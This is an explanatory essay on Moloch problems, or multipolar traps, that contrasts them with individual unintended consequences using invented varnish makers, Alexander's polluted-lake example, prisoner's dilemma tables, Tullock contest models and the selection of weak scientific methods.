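# Moloch problems: how competitive races to the bottom differ from individual unintended consequences

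## What is a Moloch problem, and what is an unintended consequence?

In a Moloch problem, also called a multipolar trap, competing actors each do best by making a harmful choice, though all of them would be better off if everyone refrained. The name Moloch comes from an ancient god of child sacrifice, by way of a poem and a blog essay, and people now apply it to arms races, pollution, tax competition between governments and the development of artificial intelligence. The idea of an unintended consequence is older and broader, covering any result of an action that the actor did not aim for. Usually a single actor causes the result by failing to foresee a side effect or giving it too little weight, and could have avoided the harm by acting differently.

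Two invented cases from the varnish trade show the difference. In the first, a company sells a varnish that dries in an hour. It tested the fumes in a ventilated workshop but didn't consider that people might varnish a bedroom floor in winter with the windows shut. Customers complain of headaches, so the company changes the formula. The change also benefits the company, because customers who get headaches don't buy the varnish again. This is an individual mistake because the company did not foresee the side effect and could fix it without waiting for anyone else.

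In the other case, all the varnish makers in a country pay for an expensive test that checks every batch for a toxic impurity. Buyers cannot tell which tins have been tested. One company drops the test, lowers its price and starts taking customers. The others drop it too, because any company that kept paying for it would lose its trade. Prices settle at the lower level, each company has about the same market share as before, and all of them now risk a poisoning scandal that would put buyers off every brand of varnish. A memo explaining the danger would not help, because the managers already knew about it when they dropped the test.

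The entry on unintended consequences at Econlib, an online library of economics, goes back to the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who held that a bad economist looks only at the visible effect of a policy, while a good one also considers the effects "that must be foreseen". The usual starting point for systematic work is "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", a 1936 article by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton that traces such consequences to five sources.

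Merton's word was "unanticipated", which differs from "unintended". The varnish makers who dropped the test anticipated the danger but did not intend it, since no manager wanted a poisoned customer. If an unintended consequence is just a result nobody aimed at, the harm in a trap is one too, so the phrase alone does not distinguish a trap from an individual unintended consequence. They differ in whether the actor could have fixed the problem alone and gained by it.

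### Where the name comes from

In the Hebrew Bible, Leviticus forbids the Israelites to give their children to Moloch. Scholars thought Moloch was the name of a Canaanite god until 1935, when Otto Eissfeldt argued from Punic inscriptions that the word meant a kind of sacrifice. Scholars still disagree about its meaning, but modern writers use it as the name of a god.

Allen Ginsberg put Moloch into the second part of his 1955 poem "Howl". According to his own annotations, as reported in Historical Materialism's *Allen Ginsberg*, he took the word from Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* and the image from drug-induced visions of the upper storeys of a San Francisco hotel. The first part of the poem lists people who broke down or were destroyed. In a 1995 session with students, transcribed in the Allen Ginsberg Project's *Georgian Court Q & A* (2024), Ginsberg explained that the second part asks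 what caused this in America. His answer starts with an external idol, which he identified with "hyper-technology, hyper-industrialization", and ends with "Moloch within the mind".

In the Language Log post *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), the linguist Mark Liberman traced how the name Moloch passed from Ginsberg's poem into game theory. The title of a paper on AI models had puzzled him. The Bible condemns many false gods, and he wondered why the title named Moloch. The paper's bibliography led him to "Meditations on Moloch", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander published on July 30, 2014, and the essay led him to Ginsberg, who repeats the name 39 times in the second part of the poem.

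### Alexander's essay

Alexander uses Moloch to explain why things stay the way they are even when everybody hates them. A common reading, including in Historical Materialism, is that Ginsberg's Moloch stands for capitalism. Alexander thinks capitalism is a large part of it but too narrow an explanation, because he sees the same pattern in animal populations, tumours and legislatures.

In his definition, competitors are all trying to get more of something, X, and they get a chance to sacrifice some other value for more of it. Those who take it prosper, and those who refuse die out. Afterwards everyone's relative status is about the same, but "everyone's absolute status is worse than before" ("everyone" here has to mean the survivors). The process then moves on to the next value, until nothing is left to trade away. This last step is a forecast that goes well beyond the rest of the definition,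 since a trap can make all the competitors lose one value and then stop.

The essay has fourteen main examples. In the first ten, competition is fierce enough to ruin anyone who holds back. Rats breed until they fill their island, and those that spend all their time looking for food outcompete those that spend some of it on art, until no rat makes art. A garment manufacturer who would like to pay better wages cannot raise prices without losing to cheaper rivals. Families take on second jobs to outbid one another for houses near good schools, and end up with the same houses. States pay for armies that mostly cancel out, and fish farmers pollute a lake they share. Some of these cases involve no decision. The artistic rats die out because they leave fewer descendants. This is selection, in which actors who keep a standard that puts them at a disadvantage shrink or disappear, and those who drop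 it take their place. It can produce the same result as deliberate strategy.

In the last four examples, some outside force, usually social stigma, limits the competition, so it leads to waste rather than the ruin seen in the others. Scientists, for instance, stick with a weak statistical method because whoever switched first to a stricter one would have fewer striking results to publish. Officials leave corporate subsidies alone because they need the donors. Alexander repeatedly says that the remedy is obvious from a "god's-eye view" but that nobody inside the system can carry it out alone.

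In a later illustration, coffee growers adopt a pesticide that makes their customers ill without the customers knowing. Competition pushes the growers to use it, but the illness depends just as much on hidden information, and an honest label might be enough to end the harm.

The second half of the essay is about the future. Alexander names four things that keep traps from consuming everything: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to erode the first three and doubts that coordination will keep up. His solution is a "gardener", a single power strong enough to end the competition, and he hopes this will be a superintelligent AI that shares human values. He also has some sympathy for the argument that a monarch has already won every contest and so answers to no incentive, though he adds that monarchy risks a Stalin.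 The argument's premise looks wrong, because monarchs have to keep generals and officials content and compete every day to stay on the throne.

### The trap in a table

The first of Alexander's fourteen examples is the prisoner's dilemma. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Liv Boeree called the two-person version the simplest form of Moloch. In the usual story, a prosecutor separates two robbery suspects and offers each one freedom for testifying if the other stays silent. The varnish trade has the same structure with only two companies. The numbers below, from the entry *Prisoners' Dilemma* (2005) in a glossary of game theory, can stand for profits, with company A's first in each cell.

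| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A skips the test** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A makes 2 by testing and 3 by skipping. If B skips, A makes 0 by testing and 1 by skipping. Skipping is A's dominant choice, meaning it is better for A whatever B does. B faces the same figures, so both skip and each makes 1.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no actor gains by changing only its own choice. A company that went back to testing by itself would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. The outcome is also worse for all, or Pareto-inferior, because another available outcome (both test, 2 each) would leave every actor better off. "All" here means only the players. The table leaves out the people who breathe the varnish, and in some prisoner's dilemmas outsiders benefit when the players do badly, as the public does when two guilty robbers both confess.

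When A stops testing, it gains 1 whatever B does, and B loses 2, falling either from 2 to 0 or from 3 to 1. B's loss is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the actor, and A has no reason to count it. B then does the same to A. Each company gains 1 from its own decision and loses 2 from the other's, so its profit falls from 2 to 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a general form in which any payoffs ordered T > R > P > S produce this kind of game. T is the temptation payoff for being the only one to defect (to make the harmful choice), R the reward when both hold back, P the punishment when both defect, and S the "sucker" payoff for holding back alone. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs, so both can end up defecting without suspecting or misjudging the other. The payoffs don't have to represent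 selfish aims. Two charities that each care only about their own good cause can both end up achieving less than if both had held back.

The table describes a single round. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran the first known experiment on the game, in which two colleagues played it a hundred times in a row. The players did not defect in every round. John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, commented on a draft of their report that this result does not settle what is rational in a one-shot game, because a player in a long series can punish the other later.

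An equilibrium can also hold when no choice is dominant. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must help to kill anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rule. Each citizen obeys because the others do. If the others stopped, each would gladly stop too, so obedience is not dominant, and a country without shocks would be just as stable once reached. The varnish companies have no second equilibrium like this, and neither do the scientists in Ruby and Ravid's *Moloch* (2023), a short reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum. The scientists spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with one another, but win no more money for it. If they all promised to limit that time, each would gain by breaking the promise.

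### Does the name add anything?

None of this is new to game theorists, and some readers have asked what the name Moloch adds. *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent?* (Arepo, 2024) invited people to match terms from two overlapping communities with older academic ones. The two were effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the rationalists, among whom Alexander's essay is a standard reference. The suggested matches for Moloch included the tragedy of the commons and a coordination failure caused by a "positional arms race". One participant asked whether Moloch was "just a fanciful term for coordination traps". Another, Linch, conceded that the core idea, that a Nash equilibrium can be worse for all, is close to trivial.

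The historical record supports the objectors. Howard Raiffa studied the same game at about the same time as Flood and Dresher, but declined to claim its discovery. He said economists had probably known long before 1950 that dominant choices could add up to an inefficient result, a remark the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls plausible. But one version of the objection is wrong to reduce a trap to a game with several equilibria in which players get stuck in a bad one. That description fits the country of electric shocks but not the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium, so it leaves out the cases where agreeing to stop is not enough.

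The charge of redundancy seems right as a point about theory. Linch's defence was that the name lets people see the same problem from another angle, one that is "hopefully" better for teaching. Alexander's reason is more specific. He writes that talking about the system as if it were an agent "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent". People who see a terrible result tend to look for someone who wanted it. No such person exists in the varnish trade, and readers may grasp that faster from an obviously fictional culprit than from the phrase "Pareto-inferior equilibrium". This is a guess about readers, as nobody in the thread had evidence for it.

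*Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue between two friends, raises a harder objection. Carl blames the world's suffering on Mot, the Canaanite god of death, whom he uses as a symbol for missing technology, so that every uncured disease is Mot's work. Allen objects that nothing is holding technology back, since everyone starts without it and progress is hard. Carl replies that the same is true of coordination, which people also have to invent and build. He argues that the limited liability company was as important an invention as the steam engine, and that no villain is needed to explain the lack of either technology or coordination. Carl would keep Moloch as a rallying cry but stop treating it as a cause, though he accepts Allen's point that blaming Moloch at least keeps people from blaming each other.

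Carl is right to criticise explanations that stop at "Moloch did it". Alexander saw Moloch in Las Vegas, while Carl sees the same casinos as a feat of commercial organisation, and the name gives no way to decide between these views. A payoff table is more useful because people can check the numbers and sometimes change them. Suppose a regulator fines each varnish company 2 for skipping the test. If its rival tests, a company now makes 1 by skipping and 2 by testing. If its rival skips, it makes −1 by skipping and 0 by testing. Testing has become the dominant choice without any change in the managers.

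## How can competition produce a harm that every competitor sees coming?

The varnish makers skipped the test even though they knew it was dangerous to do so. Competition can produce such harm in at least three ways. A competitor may keep all the benefit of a harmful act while everyone shares the damage. A reward may go to whoever ranks highest, so that each competitor has to match the others' efforts. Or those who do the harmful thing may grow faster than the rest, whether or not anyone decided to race. Real cases often mix these mechanisms, but goodwill and foresight affect each one differently.

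### Shared costs: a lake with a thousand fish farms

*Meditations on Moloch* uses a polluted lake as its example of shared costs. Alexander quotes the example from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a critique of free-market politics that he wrote around 2012 and reposted in 2017. A thousand identical fish farms, each with its own owner, would each earn $1,000 a month in clean water. But each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit, including its own, by $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody makes any money. Then someone invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. All the farms install it, and each makes $700 a month.

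One owner, Steve, gets tired of paying for his filter and turns it off. He now earns $999 and everyone else earns $699. The others notice and start turning theirs off too. If k farms run without a filter, each of them earns 1,000 − k dollars, and each farm that still filters earns 700 − k.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
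| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

To see why the filters keep going off, take any one owner and suppose that m of the other farms already pollute. With the filter running, this owner earns 700 − m. Without it there are m + 1 polluters, so the owner earns 1,000 − (m + 1), which is 999 − m. The difference is $299 for every value of m. Turning the filter off saves $300 and costs the owner $1 in dirtier water, so it is the dominant choice, just as skipping the test was in the two-company table. The remaining $999 of damage falls on the neighbours. (An owner who held a large part of the lake would bear more of the damage and might decide differently.)

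As long as fewer than 300 farms pollute, Steve and the other polluters earn more than they did when everyone filtered. Beyond that point, even they earn less. When 400 farms pollute, Steve is down to $600, and he goes round the lake asking everyone to sign a pact. He is right that the pact would leave everyone better off, but he would still earn $299 more by leaving his own filter off, just as he did on the first day.

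In the story, everyone signs except Mike, who goes on polluting and earns $999 while the signers earn $699. Some of the signers then want to earn what Mike earns. Each owner wants the pact to exist but would do better as the only one outside it. A pact that took effect only once all thousand owners had signed would remove Mike's reason for holding out, since his refusal would leave him with a polluted lake and no profit. But it would give each owner a veto and would not stop a signer from quietly turning off the filter later.

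Customers can run into the same problem when they try to punish a company. Alexander imagines a firm, Wanda's Widgets, with a million customers who each spend $100 a year. It does something that appals all of them but earns it an extra $10 million. Its rival charges $150 for an equally good widget. A customer who switches pays $50 more and costs Wanda $100, which makes no difference to a company gaining $10 million. Only a boycott by more than 100,000 people would make the conduct unprofitable, and anyone who expects a boycott of that size can leave it to the others. Unlike the lake, this case has a tipping point, so the customer whose departure would make the conduct unprofitable might have a reason to leave, but nobody among a million strangers knows who that customer is.

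Alexander's real-world example is the northern cod fishery off Canada. Environmentalists warned that the stock would collapse. The fishermen were worried too, but each expected competitors to catch whatever he left. The stock collapsed and they went out of business. Alexander blames resistance to regulation for the lack of strict quotas. Canada did set quotas in the years before the collapse, but it set them too high, partly because government scientists had overestimated the number of fish. The fishermen's reasoning matches the lake example, but competition explains only part of the collapse.

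### Rewards that depend on rank

Pollution is a by-product of fish farming. When a reward depends on rank, the waste comes from the effort of competing.

Suppose two researchers apply for one grant. Winning is worth 100 hours of work to each, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total hours the two spend applying. If both spend 5 hours, each has an even chance and comes out 45 hours ahead on average (half of 100, minus 5).

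But the best reply to a rival who spends 5 hours is to spend about 17, which raises the chance of winning to 77%. The best reply to 17 hours is about 24, and the best reply to 24 is 25. The escalation ends there, because 25 is also the best reply to 25. The chances are even again, but each researcher now comes out only 25 hours ahead instead of 45. Together they have spent 50 hours competing for a grant worth 100. More applicants make this worse. Ten would spend 9 hours each, or 90 in all, and each would come out one hour ahead.

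The escalation happens because each applicant expects the other to be close behind. Extra effort is not a dominant choice here, since the best reply to a rival who spent 100 hours would be not to apply at all. A tool that let both applicants write twice as fast would not save them any time. Each one's share of the total would stay the same at any given number of hours, so both would still spend 25 hours and the funder would receive longer or more polished applications.

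Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, analysed a more realistic version, with many scientists whose ideas differ in value. The funder sees only how strong each proposal is, but a strong proposal is easier to write about a good idea, so the competition helps the funder find the better ideas. The example of two equal researchers leaves out this benefit. Getting it takes more effort when money is short, because scientists with good ideas then compete mainly against one another, and each must either work harder for the same chance of funding or accept a smaller one.

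In the extreme case where reviewers judge perfectly and only one of many proposals can win, the effort of writing proposals uses up everything the grant adds to science. Reviewers' errors reduce the waste, because applicants gain less from perfecting a proposal if the panel cannot tell it from the next best. The model also offers a way to check that competition for rank causes the waste. If the funder sets a bar and draws lots among all the proposals that clear it, applicants no longer need to beat the others above the bar, and much of the waste disappears, though the funded ideas are somewhat weaker on average.

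The scientists in Gross and Bergstrom's initial model care only about the value of their own research. When Gross and Bergstrom added promotion and prestige as further reasons to want a grant, a programme with few awards could hold science back more than it advanced it.

The numbers in their examples are illustrative, and direct evidence is thin. One survey they cite found that faculty at leading American universities spent 19% of their research time on proposals. Writing a proposal can sharpen an idea, and Gross and Bergstrom assume in their main example that this benefit makes up for a third of the effort. *Reforming competitive global public health funding* (2026) suggests that the benefit is smaller in public health, where organisations can rarely reuse the material from a failed bid. The most telling case is from Australia, where the national medical research council halved the length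 of its main application form in 2014 and researchers then spent more time on their applications than before. This is a single anecdote, but it is what one would expect if competition, rather than the form, determines the amount of effort.

A similar squeeze is under way in Europe. The European Research Council's latest call for Starting Grants, which support early-career researchers, drew 7,710 applications, 60% more than the year before, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) gives a projected success rate of 4.8%, down from 8.8%. AI tools explain part of the rise because they have made applications easier to write. The council also opened the scheme to researchers up to ten years past their doctorate, instead of two to seven, so some of the extra applications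 come from people who could not have applied before. That change cannot explain the 37% rise between 2024 and 2026 in applications for the council's Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers.

*Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* (2011) described an earlier squeeze of this kind at the US National Science Foundation, where the number of proposals had risen 40% since 2001. The paper called it the Scientist's Dilemma, after the prisoner's dilemma.

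The economist Robert Frank applies this kind of reasoning to household spending in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005). He reports that most people would rather live in a 3,000-square-foot house while others have 2,000 square feet than in a 4,000-square-foot house while others have 6,000. With holidays, most would rather have four weeks while others have six than two weeks while others have one. Frank concludes that housing is a positional good, meaning one whose value depends heavily on how it compares with what others have, and that holiday time is much less positional.

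Frank's argument depends on the contrast between the two goods. He illustrates it with an arms race between two countries that must divide their resources between weapons and consumption. Consuming less than a rival country is unpleasant, but having fewer weapons could mean losing independence. Both countries therefore shift resources into weapons and end up no safer, with less to consume. If falling behind in consumption hurt as much as falling behind in weapons, the two pressures would cancel out and there would be no arms race. By the same logic, households spend too much on houses and take too little time off.

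Frank thinks this happens mainly because many important rewards depend on relative spending, and less because of envy, which he admits deserves no support from public policy. A family that spends less on housing than its neighbours may have to send its children to a worse school, even if it cares little about the neighbours' kitchens. In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (2008) he argues that such losses are large and tangible enough to count as harm to others in John Stuart Mill's sense, not just as hurt feelings.

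It is less clear how much of ordinary life works this way. Frank points out that the median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the growth that standard theory predicts. He attributes this to a cascade in which the rich build bigger houses, the people just below them adjust their idea of an acceptable house, and so on down the scale. He may be right, but house sizes alone cannot show that buyers would have preferred an agreement to limit them. In a 2006 critique, Kashdan and Klein called several of his assumptions shaky, including that leisure is much less positional than the things he wants to tax. This objection is central because, on Frank's own account, the race disappears if people compare holidays as keenly as they compare houses. The case is stronger for school places and weapons, where the reward itself depends on rank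 and the argument doesn't require guessing how people feel.

### Selection: a race that nobody decides to enter

Fish farmers and grant applicants choose what to do, whereas Alexander's artistic rats left fewer descendants. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) works out the logic of selection for business firms and illustrates it with a road trip. Thousands of travellers set out from Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road. If the petrol stations moved to another road, the traffic would appear there instead, although no traveller had changed route.

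Firms that make a profit survive, whatever the reason for it, and firms that make losses disappear. Alchian writes in a heading that "Success is based on results, not motivation". Survivors only have to do better than their actual competitors, so they need not be good in absolute terms. An economist can therefore predict how the mix of firms in a market will change without predicting that any particular firm will change.

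The speed of such a change is easy to work out. Suppose that varnish makers who cut corners grow by 10% a year and careful ones by 5%, and that the corner-cutters start with 1% of the market. Their sales are then one ninety-ninth of the careful firms' sales. Each year this ratio grows by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. For the corner-cutters to hold half the market the ratio has to grow 99-fold, and the number of years this takes is

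ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 99.

For a long time the market hardly seems to change. The corner-cutters hold 3% of it after 25 years, 9% after 50, a quarter after 75, half after 99 and about 92% after 150, though no firm has changed its policy. A wider gap in growth rates speeds up the takeover roughly in proportion. If the corner-cutters grew by 15% a year, which doubles the gap, they would reach half the market in about 50 years. At 25% a year, they would reach it in about 26.

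The example leaves out a good deal, including other limits on selection and the ways laws, customers and managers could change over a century. The careful firms also keep growing throughout, even as their share falls. The arithmetic doesn't make the result worse for everyone, since the corner-cutters do very well. Selection leads to a trap only if the advantage of cutting corners depends on others not doing it, or if the damage eventually reaches everyone, as a poisoning scandal would reach every brand of varnish.

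Researchers have studied the mechanism closely in science. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 laboratories that all have "the utmost integrity". None of them cheats or plans strategically. The effort each lab puts into rigorous methods can range from 1 to 100, and all labs start at 75. More effort means fewer false positives (results that seem to confirm a false hypothesis) but also fewer studies, because careful work takes longer. Journals in the model publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

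In the model, one in ten new hypotheses is true, and a laboratory detects a true one 80% of the time. A careful laboratory, at the starting effort of 75, has about a 63% chance of beginning a new study in any round, and 12.5% of its studies give a positive result. A laboratory at the minimum effort of 1 begins a study every round, and 68% of its studies give a positive result, mostly because it finds support for two thirds of the false hypotheses it tests. It publishes almost nine times as much as the careful laboratory, but about 88% of its published findings are false, compared with 36% for the careful one.

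In Smaldino and McElreath's model, one of the older laboratories closes at the end of each round. A laboratory with a strong publication record founds a new one, which inherits its methods with small random changes. Over a million rounds, average effort falls and false findings multiply. In a second version, laboratories can repeat one another's studies, and a laboratory whose result fails to hold up loses 100 times the value of a publication. Even when half of all studies are repeats, effort still falls to its lowest level, though more slowly. The careless laboratories that happen not to be caught do best, and they found the new laboratories.

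To see whether real science looks like this, the two researchers gathered 44 reviews of statistical power, the probability that a study detects a real effect. Low power is a well-known weakness, and a much-cited paper urged psychologists to address it as early as 1962. Yet in studies from 1960 to 2011, the average power to detect a small effect was 0.24 and showed no sign of improvement, so decades of warnings seem to have had no effect on it.

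This fits selection, but it would also fit scientists who knowingly run small studies because they are quick to publish. Smaldino and McElreath think both probably play a part and say the evidence cannot settle the question. The simulated laboratories cannot change their methods once they exist, so the simulation shows that methods can decline without bad intentions, but not how far good intentions might slow the decline. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019) gives the minimum conditions for such a decline as a bottleneck in hiring or promotion and measures of success that poor methods can inflate.

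Selection can also hide the harm from the people who cause it. Researchers may believe in a faulty method because their teachers used it, and their teachers got jobs partly because it produced publishable results. Smaldino and McElreath note that common misunderstandings of statistics tend to make positive results more likely, and that misunderstandings that hurt careers are much rarer.

### Why knowing about the harm does not stop it

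A fish farmer who knows exactly what will happen to the lake still gains $299 a month by turning the filter off. Caring about the neighbours could change the decision. Turning the filter off costs them $999 in total, so an owner who valued a neighbour's dollar at more than about 30 cents of their own would leave it running. If all the owners cared that much, which wouldn't take heroic kindness, the lake would stay clean. Shared costs therefore trap decent people who put their own business well ahead of other people's. They can also trap people who are generous to someone other than their neighbours, such as a thousand owners who each give all their profits to a different hospital.

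Goodwill helps less where rewards depend on rank, because a well-meaning competitor often has a good reason to want to win. A researcher who believes her project will save lives does not serve that goal by letting a weaker project take the money. A government that wants only to defend itself still needs an army at least as large as its rival's. Each may wish its rivals well and regret the waste. Foresight can even increase the waste. The researcher who expected her rival to spend 5 hours spent 17 herself, and she would have spent 25 if she had expected 24.

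Under selection, careful firms' motives matter only if they affect growth. The managers of a careful varnish company can understand the danger perfectly, care about their customers and never give way, but their market share will shrink just as fast. Knowledge of the danger would help if it reached people who could change the growth rates, such as buyers who could tell which tins had passed the test.

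Shared costs give each owner a reason to turn off the filter, and selection can then remove the owners who keep theirs on. Suppose 900 farms on the lake have turned off their filters and one conscientious owner refuses, losing $200 a month. Eventually the owner's savings run out and the farm goes up for sale, and a buyer who wants to make a living from it will not run the filter.

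## Why does a trap need more than one actor?

The new owner would run the filter if they also owned enough of the other farms. Suppose they own m of the lake's 1,000 farms. Each month, a working filter on one farm prevents $1 of damage to every farm on the lake, so it saves this owner $m and costs $300. The filter therefore pays if m is greater than 300, whatever the other owners do.

### One owner, three owners, four owners

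For a sole owner of the lake, each filter costs $300 a month and saves $1,000. Leaving all the filters off would lose the owner $700,000 a month. That would be an individual mistake, which the owner could correct by switching the filters on, without anyone else's agreement. A thousand separate owners can cause the same pollution without any of them miscalculating.

Four equal owners of the thousand farms are enough to create the trap. With three equal owners, each holds about 333 farms. A filter saves its owner about $333 and costs $300, so all three keep their filters on. With four, each holds 250 farms and a filter saves its owner only $250, so all four turn theirs off. If all four filtered, each would make $175,000 a month. If one stopped while the other three kept filtering, that owner would make $187,500. Once all four have stopped, each makes nothing, and an owner who resumed filtering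 alone would lose $12,500. The payoffs have the same order as in the varnish table, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with four players.

The cutoff falls between three and four owners because of the filter's price. If the filter cost $600 a month, a sole owner would still use it, but two equal owners would pollute the lake.

In *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, Alexander argues that selling the lake off in parcels would not help, because waste drifts across the boundaries. He is right if the lake is split into a thousand parcels, or even four. With three, each owner's waste does enough damage to their other farms to make filtering worthwhile. Alexander's remedy is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone who doesn't filter.

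Steve could also try to buy the lake, but the other owners would have a reason to hold out. Suppose he buys 301 farms on the fouled lake and filters them all. Each of his farms then makes $1 a month, while each of the 699 farms he did not buy makes $301. Anyone who sees this coming will want to be the last to sell. (If Steve did end up with every farm, he might start overcharging for fish.)

Having a single legal owner isn't enough to prevent the trap either. Suppose the sole owner pays each of a thousand managers a share of their own farm's profit and lets them decide about the filters. Every manager is now in Steve's old position, so they turn the filters off. The trap depends on how many people decide separately, each based on their own profit.

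The actors in a trap also have to harm one another. In another of Alexander's examples, an amateur wasp farmer's wasps escape and sting the neighbours. He imposes an externality and may know it, but the neighbours do nothing comparable to him. If everyone agreed not to keep wasps, the neighbours would benefit and he would lose his wasps, so he isn't in a trap.

### Paying to stay level

Competition for rank gives a similar result. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the standard model in 1980, with something like a court trial or "any other two-party conflict" in mind. Economists have since applied it to lobbying, elections and research races (Sorokin and Matros, 2026, *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*). The two researchers competing for one grant were in a Tullock contest.

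Suppose n identical rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If one rival spends x and the others together spend R, that rival can expect to gain

V·x/(x + R) − x.

An extra dollar of spending raises the expected prize by V·R/(x + R)². The rival goes on spending until the extra dollar brings in exactly one dollar, which happens when

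V·R/(x + R)² = 1.

Identical rivals all spend the same amount in equilibrium, so R is (n − 1)x and x + R is nx. Putting these into the equation gives x = V(n − 1)/n² for each rival, and a total of

V(n − 1)/n.

For a prize worth 100, the formula gives these figures:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Average gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
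| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

A lone contender takes the prize without spending anything. Once there are two, each additional contender lowers what each of the others spends but raises the total. Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that identical contenders would all be better off if someone abolished the contest, since their spending doesn't change their odds.

The table shows zero for a lone contender because it counts only the cost of rivalry. A laboratory with no competitors still has to pay for its research. The other figures depend on how strongly spending affects the result. If a rival's chances depend on the square root of its spending, outspending the others helps less. Every total in the table then halves, and ten rivals waste less than two did before.

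To count as a trap, the contest must also leave every rival worse off, and it may not when rivals differ. Corchón shows that when one of two rivals values the prize at more than about 2.4 times what the other does, that rival does better in the contest than in a coin toss, because the other makes little effort. With values of 300 and 100, the keener rival can expect 169 from the contest and 150 from the coin toss. The other can expect 6 instead of 50 and would want to replace the contest with the coin toss, but the keener one would refuse.

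Sorokin and Matros question another assumption in Tullock's formula, that extra effort by whichever rival is ahead always makes the other's effort less effective. This fits a patent race in which the leader can block others from a line of research. But where patents are weak and knowledge leaks, the leader's research can make the follower's more productive. Their alternative model allows for both effects, and in it spending is usually highest when the feedback between the rivals' efforts is at some intermediate strength. A contest needs at least two rivals, but their number is a poor guide to the amount of waste unless one also knows how the contest works.

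In laboratory contests, people spend more than the theory predicts. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed the evidence and found a median excess of 72% over the equilibrium. At that rate, two rivals would together spend 86 on a prize worth 100. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, revisited analyses of 30 Tullock contests in which the excess grew with the number of contestants.

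Some of this may come from the pleasure of winning, which Sheremeta lists among the possible explanations, and some may come from error, which can make a trap worse. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study rivals who overrate the effect of their own spending but judge everyone else's correctly. With two rivals, overconfidence reduces spending because each thinks the prize is nearly won. With many rivals, each expects to lose, and overconfidence raises spending by making an extra dollar look more useful than it is.

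In the simplest version of the model, ten rivals who each overestimate the effect of their own spending by half spend a total of 122 on a prize worth 100. Rivals who judged that effect correctly would spend 90. The extra 32 is an individual mistake on top of a trap, because at 122 each rival loses about 2 on average and any one of them would gain by dropping out, whereas at 90 no rival could gain by leaving.

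### How many have to join in?

One unfiltered farm hardly affects its neighbours. The lake is ruined only through convergence, when many owners make the same choice. By contrast, a single faulty varnish can give its buyers headaches whatever other companies do.

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) introduced a number for how many people would have to hold back to make it worthwhile. The hockey example comes from a magazine report about Teddy Green, a Boston player who suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. One player admitted that playing without a helmet was foolish but said he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". Another, Don Awrey, swore to start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that people who watched the Boston games on television knew he hadn't.

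Schelling's k is the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraint even if everyone else carries on. On the lake, each owner in a group that filters together gains $1 a month from each of the group's filters and pays $300, so k is 301. The calculation is the same as the one for ownership, because a group that acts together has the same gains and costs as a single owner of its farms. The lake's farms could form three groups of 301, with 97 left over.

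A group of 301 would still be hard to hold together. Each member would make $1 a month, which is more than on a fully polluted lake, but each outsider would make $301. A member who left would make $300, so only a binding agreement would keep members in the group.

The size of k also depends on what outsiders can do. Schelling compares a lighthouse with whaling. A few shipowners can find a lighthouse worth paying for, however many others use it for free. Whalers who limit their catch leave more whales for the rest, and if enough vessels hunt without limit, those who hold back won't gain from doing so, however many of them there are. The lake is more like the lighthouse, because each filter is worth $1 to every farm no matter how many farms there are.

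Schelling then asks what happens if everyone joins one of two equal blocs, each of which decides for its members. This does not always help, and he finds four possible outcomes. Each bloc may do best by restraint whatever the other does, as two owners with 500 farms each would. Each may do best by matching the other's choice, whether restrained or harmful, which is called a stag hunt. Each may do best by choosing the opposite of the other. Or the two blocs may still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

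### Two rivals are enough

An arms race between two countries can be a prisoner's dilemma of that last kind. Here k is 2, since neither gains by disarming alone but both gain by disarming together. Two actors are therefore enough for a trap, even if each one's contribution is large.

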